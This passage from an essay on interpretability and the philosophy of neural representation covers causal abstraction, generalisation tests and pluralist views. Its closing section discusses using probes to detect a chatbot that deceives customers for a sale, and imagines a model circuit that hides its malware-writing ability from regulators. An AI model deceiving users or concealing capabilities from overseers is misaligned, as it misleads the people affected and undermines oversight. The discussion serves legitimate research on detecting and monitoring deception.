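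Harding's control condition can exclude the carry feature if the answer's tens digit is on the list of protected properties. The parasite works by pushing the activation towards a different answer, so a probe for that digit should detect the change. But the condition might also exclude a genuine carry. In 27 + 64, the tens digit of the answer is 2 + 6 + 1, where the 1 is the carry. If a layer stores these three numbers, a linear probe can add them up and predict 9. Changing the carry to 0 would change the prediction to 8, which would also violate the condition. To decide whether the digit belongs on the list, the researcher has to know whether the layer already stores the answer or only the numbers that later layers will add.

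## Generalisation and explanatory purpose as limits on what counts

A researcher who cannot decide which properties to protect can still ask whether a claim helps predict the network's behaviour. If Llama3.1-8b really uses a carry, knowing this should help us predict how it adds numbers that are new to it. Nicholas Shea proposed a condition of this kind in 2007. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, we are justified in saying that a network represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the network generalises to new inputs.

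Geiger and colleagues consider this sensible for anyone who wants to predict behaviour on a wide-ranging task. They think it would be hard to ask for more than their minimal notion of implementation if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one time. But researchers almost never want such a narrow explanation. They see only a small sample of what a network does, they often want to know how it will behave after further training, and nobody can list every instance of a task such as summarising a text.

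### How a new input can expose a contrived map

Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. We might suppose that the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. If so, and if the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed at the task with arrows. If the child failed, we would conclude that the state we had taken to represent sameness did so only within a limited domain, at best.

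For the same prediction to work in a network, a pair of arrows has to put the vehicle for "these match" into the right state. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely when the vehicle is foreign to how the network works. Their second circuit shows how it could fail. Its idle variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $D_2$ holds the answer, and the map sets $E_1 = D_1$ and $E_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$.

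Suppose that arrows confuse $D_1$ but not $D_2$, and that the input is two upward arrows followed by two stars:

| | First pair matches ($E_1$) | Second pair matches ($E_2$) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 1 | yes |
| What the algorithm predicts after a mistake about the arrows | 0 | 1 | no |
| The circuit, read through the map | 0 | 0 | yes |

A researcher who sees that $E_1$ is 0, and knows that the circuit has always handled stars correctly, will predict "no". The circuit answers "yes", because its answer does not depend on $D_1$. The map also implies that the circuit has made a mistake about the stars, which is false by any ordinary standard. In the hand-built network, the answer depends on the units that compare the first pair, so the same mistake would produce the "no" that the algorithm predicts.

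However, if $D_1$ handles arrows as well as $D_2$ does, the contrived description still predicts every answer correctly. A new input can show that the map is contrived only if it affects the idle part of the circuit differently from the active part.

The map in the theorem's proof fails sooner if we have to build it from a sample. If we build it for the two-bit network and the detour algorithm without the input (1, 1), seven of the 16 pairings of base and source involve the missing input. Pairing (1, 1) with itself still gives the right answer, because the intervention changes nothing. The other six answers depend on how we happened to pair off the leftover points of the plane. There are $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of answers, and only one agrees with the algorithm. By contrast, the simpler algorithm that stores $P$ and reports it needs no re-description of the activations and gets all seven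 pairings right.

But a map built from all four inputs makes no mistakes. The theorem guarantees a map that works for every possible input, so no input is new to it. Generalisation therefore can't show that such a map doesn't exist or that it gives wrong answers. It tests claims reached from limited data. This fits Geiger and colleagues' report of Shea's condition as a limit on what we are justified in claiming, but it means that the condition does not by itself define representation.

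### Evidence from new names and new currencies

Whether a map generalises depends heavily on which inputs count as new. In the indirect object task, the flexible map that Sutter and colleagues fitted to a random language model worked on new sentences but failed when the names were also new.

This is probably because the map had learned separately, for each familiar name, which activation would make the random model produce it. That would be enough for a new sentence about Juana and Kristi, but not for a name that was not in the map's training data. The algorithm does not depend on particular names, so anyone who claims that a network implements it should expect success with any name the network can read.

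The test with new names therefore excludes a case that passes the ordinary test. But it is a fair test of representation only if maps of the same kind pass it on a model that does use the order of the names. If they failed there too, we could conclude only that the maps were too flexible for the amount of data.

Geiger and colleagues cite more positive evidence from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. The variables helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task on which other methods of prediction could fail. One task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gives the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already had.

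For example, suppose a model compares a price with the lower limit, then with the upper limit, and researchers have found a direction for each comparison using prices in US dollars. They then read the same two directions when the model is given a price in lira. They predict a correct answer if both values are right and a mistake if either is wrong. They could not predict which lira questions the model will get right from a high score on dollar questions. A direction that still works for lira also represents something more general than "this many dollars is above the limit".

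Unlike the test with new names, this test concerns what a model does when nobody edits its activations. The difference matters for parasite features because they can pass intervention tests on new inputs. The parasite that links gender to the verb does so only when a researcher intervenes. In normal operation, its gender value should not predict whether the model gets the verb's number right.

Prediction without intervention isn't enough either. Suppose an unclear sentence disturbs both the idle unit C and the units that produce the answer. C's errors would then coincide with the network's, so a researcher could predict the network's errors from C even though the network never uses C. A test of generalisation can therefore strengthen a test of causal use, but can't replace it.

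### How far a claim has to generalise

When the child fails with arrows, we narrow the content from "these match" to "these match, and they are shapes or faces". If we may do this after every failure, no claim about what is represented can ever fail. A look-up table that works for ten sentences could then count as representing "the subject is plural, in one of these ten sentences". A narrower claim predicts less, but no particular amount of narrowing marks the point where something stops being a representation.

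It can also be correct to attribute a narrow content to a state. Othello-GPT's directions for the squares of the board do not need to work for chess. A network may also fail on new inputs for reasons unrelated to the state in question. If its early layers cannot distinguish an upward arrow from a downward one, a later layer lacks the information needed to compare them, even if it represents sameness well.

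Generalisation is more useful for choosing between contents that fit the known cases equally or almost equally well. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the equality algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, unlike the ordinary algorithm, so we would select it if we chose by interchange-intervention accuracy. The disjunction problem then returns, because according to this algorithm the network has made no mistake.

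They suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still explain more, since simple algorithms probably predict new cases better. They cite research finding that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour short descriptions. They also mention Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found signs that general algorithms gradually replace memorised answers inside a network as it starts to generalise.

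If the error is isolated, this gives us a reason to say that the network misrepresents the odd pair. But suppose we test more objects and find that the network treats every shape as the same as its mirror image. The algorithm with the exception was then a clue to a general rule, and "the same apart from reflection" predicts new answers better than "the same" does. The network would still give wrong answers on the task its designers had in mind, but the mistake would no longer show that its internal state was false.

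### Whether a claim transfers to another network

A researcher may also want a claim to hold for networks with different random seeds or sizes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for what stays the same across such changes and then asking again whether neurons, features or circuits were the right things to study. In the work it reviews, the algorithms that circuits carry out stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although the components involved changed. Similarly, individual features were unstable across independently trained sparse autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

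To compare two networks in this way, we need to know which differences between their activations matter. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove an exact result about this in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They start with a representation whose coordinates fall into blocks, and a causal abstraction in which each concept depends on one block. For example, three coordinates might encode an object's colour and two others its shape. Some training methods can recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined, so two networks may encode colour with different sets of three numbers.

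Let $T$ be an invertible function that turns one representation into another. Zaghw and colleagues prove that $T$ is certain to preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

$$T = \sigma \circ D$$

Here $D$ makes any invertible change to the coordinates inside each block, without mixing blocks. Then $\sigma$ rearranges the coordinates, and the researcher tracks where each block's coordinates go. Any other $T$ breaks at least one abstraction.

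Exclusive-or provides the smallest example of a forbidden change. Suppose that two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are separate blocks and each stands for its own concept. Let the new coordinates be

$$y_1 = [x_1 \neq x_2], \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

In the old coordinates, setting the first concept to 0 means setting $x_1$ to 0. In the new ones, it means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the edit depends on the state of the other block. We also need both $y_1$ and $y_2$ to work out the first concept. The new description still makes the right causal predictions if we allow these odd operations, but the concepts no longer have separate places in it. The equality algorithm had the same problem in the second circuit.

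A forbidden change can leave a particular abstraction intact. Suppose the concept is whether two bits differ. Flipping both bits whenever a bit from another block is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether the two bits differ. The theorem is about what is guaranteed for all abstractions on the blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, trained on artificial data with known underlying factors. They trained a reference model and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They changed one factor in the reference model by editing a block, then used maps fitted between matching blocks to transfer the edit to the other four models. The outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012 relative to the correct result, not much worse than the error of about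 0.008 when these models reconstructed their input without an edit.

The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. If we start from the network's units, it rules out the contrived map for the two-bit network, because that map mixes the units. But if we start from the contrived coordinates, it rules out going back to the units. The theorem therefore limits how far we can redescribe an abstraction, but it gives no reason to prefer the one we started with.

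A representation also doesn't have to transfer to other networks to be genuine. Two networks can use opposite codes for singular and plural, just as Paul Revere's lanterns could have had the opposite meanings. A researcher who wants to understand one network can study its code even if no other network uses it.

### Different concepts for different purposes

How much generalisation to require depends on what a researcher wants to predict. This suggests that looking for a single definition may be a mistake. Baker and colleagues do not offer one. They describe three concepts of representation, and deny that the more demanding ones are more correct:

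| A state represents something if it | What researchers can do with the concept | What the concept misses |
|---|---|---|
| carries information about it | Study the mathematical properties of codes and connect internal states to the data that cause them | Errors, and any way to single out one content |
| carries information that is useful for a goal or in a usable format | Explain how a system could possibly do a task | Whether anything in the system reads the state |
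| has an effect on later processing or behaviour because of what it carries | Explain how a system actually does a task, and trace a mistake to its source | States that will matter only later, and often the exact content and format |

Whether a neural response counts as a misrepresentation can depend on which concept of representation is used. Brains have an area that responds to faces, and people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that the area responds to some outlets exactly as it does to faces. On the information concept, its activity represents "a face or something that looks like one", so responding to an outlet is not an error. If we assume that the area's job is to help people recognise one another, the same response is a misrepresentation.

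That assumption about the task solves the disjunction problem, but the researcher has to supply it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of usable information cannot settle disagreements about which task or decoder is right.

Systems often contain usable information that they don't use. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which object categories could be decoded from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised what they saw. They also cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

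However, a definition of representation that requires actual use can exclude too much. Baker and colleagues imagine somebody who memorises the sound of a foreign phrase without understanding it. At first, the memory doesn't help them respond to speakers of the language, but as they learn the language, it starts to guide what they say. A researcher studying how people learn would want to count the memory as a representation from the start. The same could be true of a state in a language model that the model starts to use only after further training.

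Baker and colleagues also informally polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024, asking which concept of representation they had in mind and which they used in their publications. Some had a more demanding concept in mind than the one they used in print, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the results fit the view that researchers' evidence often supports a weaker claim than the one they care about.

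The trivial criteria remain trivial under this pluralism. Unit C represents the exclusive-or under the information concept, and so do the activations of an injective network with random weights. Pluralists can accept both claims because they do not use them to explain what the network has learned or how it reaches its answers. But a researcher who chooses the more demanding concept of actual use still has to answer all the earlier questions about maps and interventions.

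### Setting the definition aside

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond, one of Baker's co-authors, asks what the notion of representation helps scientists do. He thinks philosophers should stop asking what a representation is. They usually try to define representation because they assume that explanations in neuroscience work by attributing this special property to parts of the brain.

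Suppose you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked. You would probably think of its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. You could then use the structure of logic as a model of the wiring and test whether the wiring matched. Richmond argues that neuroscientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain in the same way. A mouse that has wandered in search of food can take a direct path home, and the distances and directions it has travelled determine that path. Scientists who think of cells in the mouse's brain as representing places and directions can use this geometrical relation as a model of what the cells do.

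The model can be wrong, since the brain may not have the causal structure the model describes. Richmond therefore counts this as a realist view, and compares it to ecology. An ecologist who says that a loss of trees reduced the number of fish can be right, even though biologists have no agreed definition of a tree or a fish. Richmond does not offer the account as a definition, and says it would be a hopeless one, because one person's navigation system is an excellent model of another's but neither represents the other.

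Disputes about content then become disputes about which model is best. Cells in a mouse's hippocampus respond to its location, and their activity also correlates with the direction in which it intends to turn. Richmond favours location because the second correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side before turning. What counts as misrepresentation also depends on what we want to model. Someone who wants to explain why a language model usually gets verbs right can treat a plural verb after "The key to the cabinets" as a misrepresentation and set it aside. Someone studying the effect of nearby nouns would include that error in what they are modelling. On Richmond's view, they do not have to agree on what the number direction really represents.

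This also lets us reject the theorem's contrived maps without proving that they violate a definition. A map that must include every answer in advance doesn't help anyone predict or understand anything, so it is a poor model. That seems right, but it makes the standard depend on prediction and simplicity. Some parasites, as we have seen, predict the results of new edits, so researchers would still have to find out that the network does not use the connection.

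Richmond relates this view to deflationism, whose main defender is Frances Egan. According to Richmond's summary, Egan holds that genuine theories of cognition describe the brain in non-representational terms, often mathematical ones. Statements about what a state represents are a "gloss" on the theory. The gloss helps people communicate and connects the mathematics to the abilities they want to explain. For a language model that adds numbers, the theory might be that certain layers combine two angles into a third, and the gloss would be that the first two angles represent 27 and 64. Without the gloss, the description of the mechanism would still be complete, but it would be harder to see why a network that combines angles in this way gets sums right.

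Williams and colleagues are pluralists who object to the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real organism. Interpretability researchers might similarly need one decomposition to control a model's output and another to understand how it generalises. On this view, it is not necessarily a problem if a small sparse autoencoder has one entry for "dog" and a larger one has an entry for each breed.

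Both dictionaries can be right, because a breed is a kind of dog. But some decompositions make incompatible claims about causes, and a researcher's purpose can determine which question they ask without determining which of these claims is true. If later layers respond to colour regardless of shape, a dictionary that has only an entry for "red square" leaves out this fact, and the claim that the network treats the combination as a single unit is false.

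### Beliefs and deception

Letting researchers assign different contents to the same representation seems less harmless when the question is whether a chatbot has lied than when it is what a direction that controls verbs represents. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker does not believe, and deception as intentionally causing somebody else to have a false belief. These definitions exclude jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. If attributing a belief were only a convenient gloss, a company could choose to say that its model was playing a role, while a customer could choose to say that it was lying.

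Williams and colleagues point out that the plan to catch lies by examining a model's internal states depends on a richer notion of deception, one for which those states matter. If we instead called a model deceptive whenever its answers persistently misled people, whatever was going on inside it, we would not need interpretability to detect deception.

A deflationist can reply that the competing descriptions usually predict different things. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a loan has no fees, and a probe finds a direction that seems to register the statement as false. The direction might track whether statements are true or whether most people believe them. Researchers can test which it tracks by using unpopular truths and common errors, and can edit the direction to see whether the chatbot's answer changes. If the direction tracks truth on new topics, and the chatbot says the opposite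 when a sale depends on it, they have good reason to intervene, and none of these findings depends on how anyone chooses to interpret the direction.

This is a good reply if the purpose is to monitor a model, because monitoring doesn't need a sharp definition of belief. Williams and colleagues take up Herrmann and Levinstein's suggestion that the more fully a state meets their requirements for belief, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. A developer can choose how much evidence should trigger an investigation and change the threshold if there are too many false alarms.

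The reply is weaker if the purpose is to decide whether a system is responsible for what it did. Finding it helpful to describe the system as having lied is not an adequate reason to blame it, because the description may help one person and not another. Baker and colleagues recognise that it sometimes matters whether something really has a property, such as being responsible when we assign punishment, or being in pain when we consider animal welfare. They also think that a system could have representations in all three of their senses without having beliefs or a mind. So even strong evidence that a model uses a representation of truth would not establish that it had lied in the full sense.

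Knowing that a model conceals something is also not enough to decide what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides the model's ability to write malicious software from regulators, another suppresses public figures' home addresses, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. An interpretability tool might classify all three as the same deceptive mechanism, but a developer should remove only the first.
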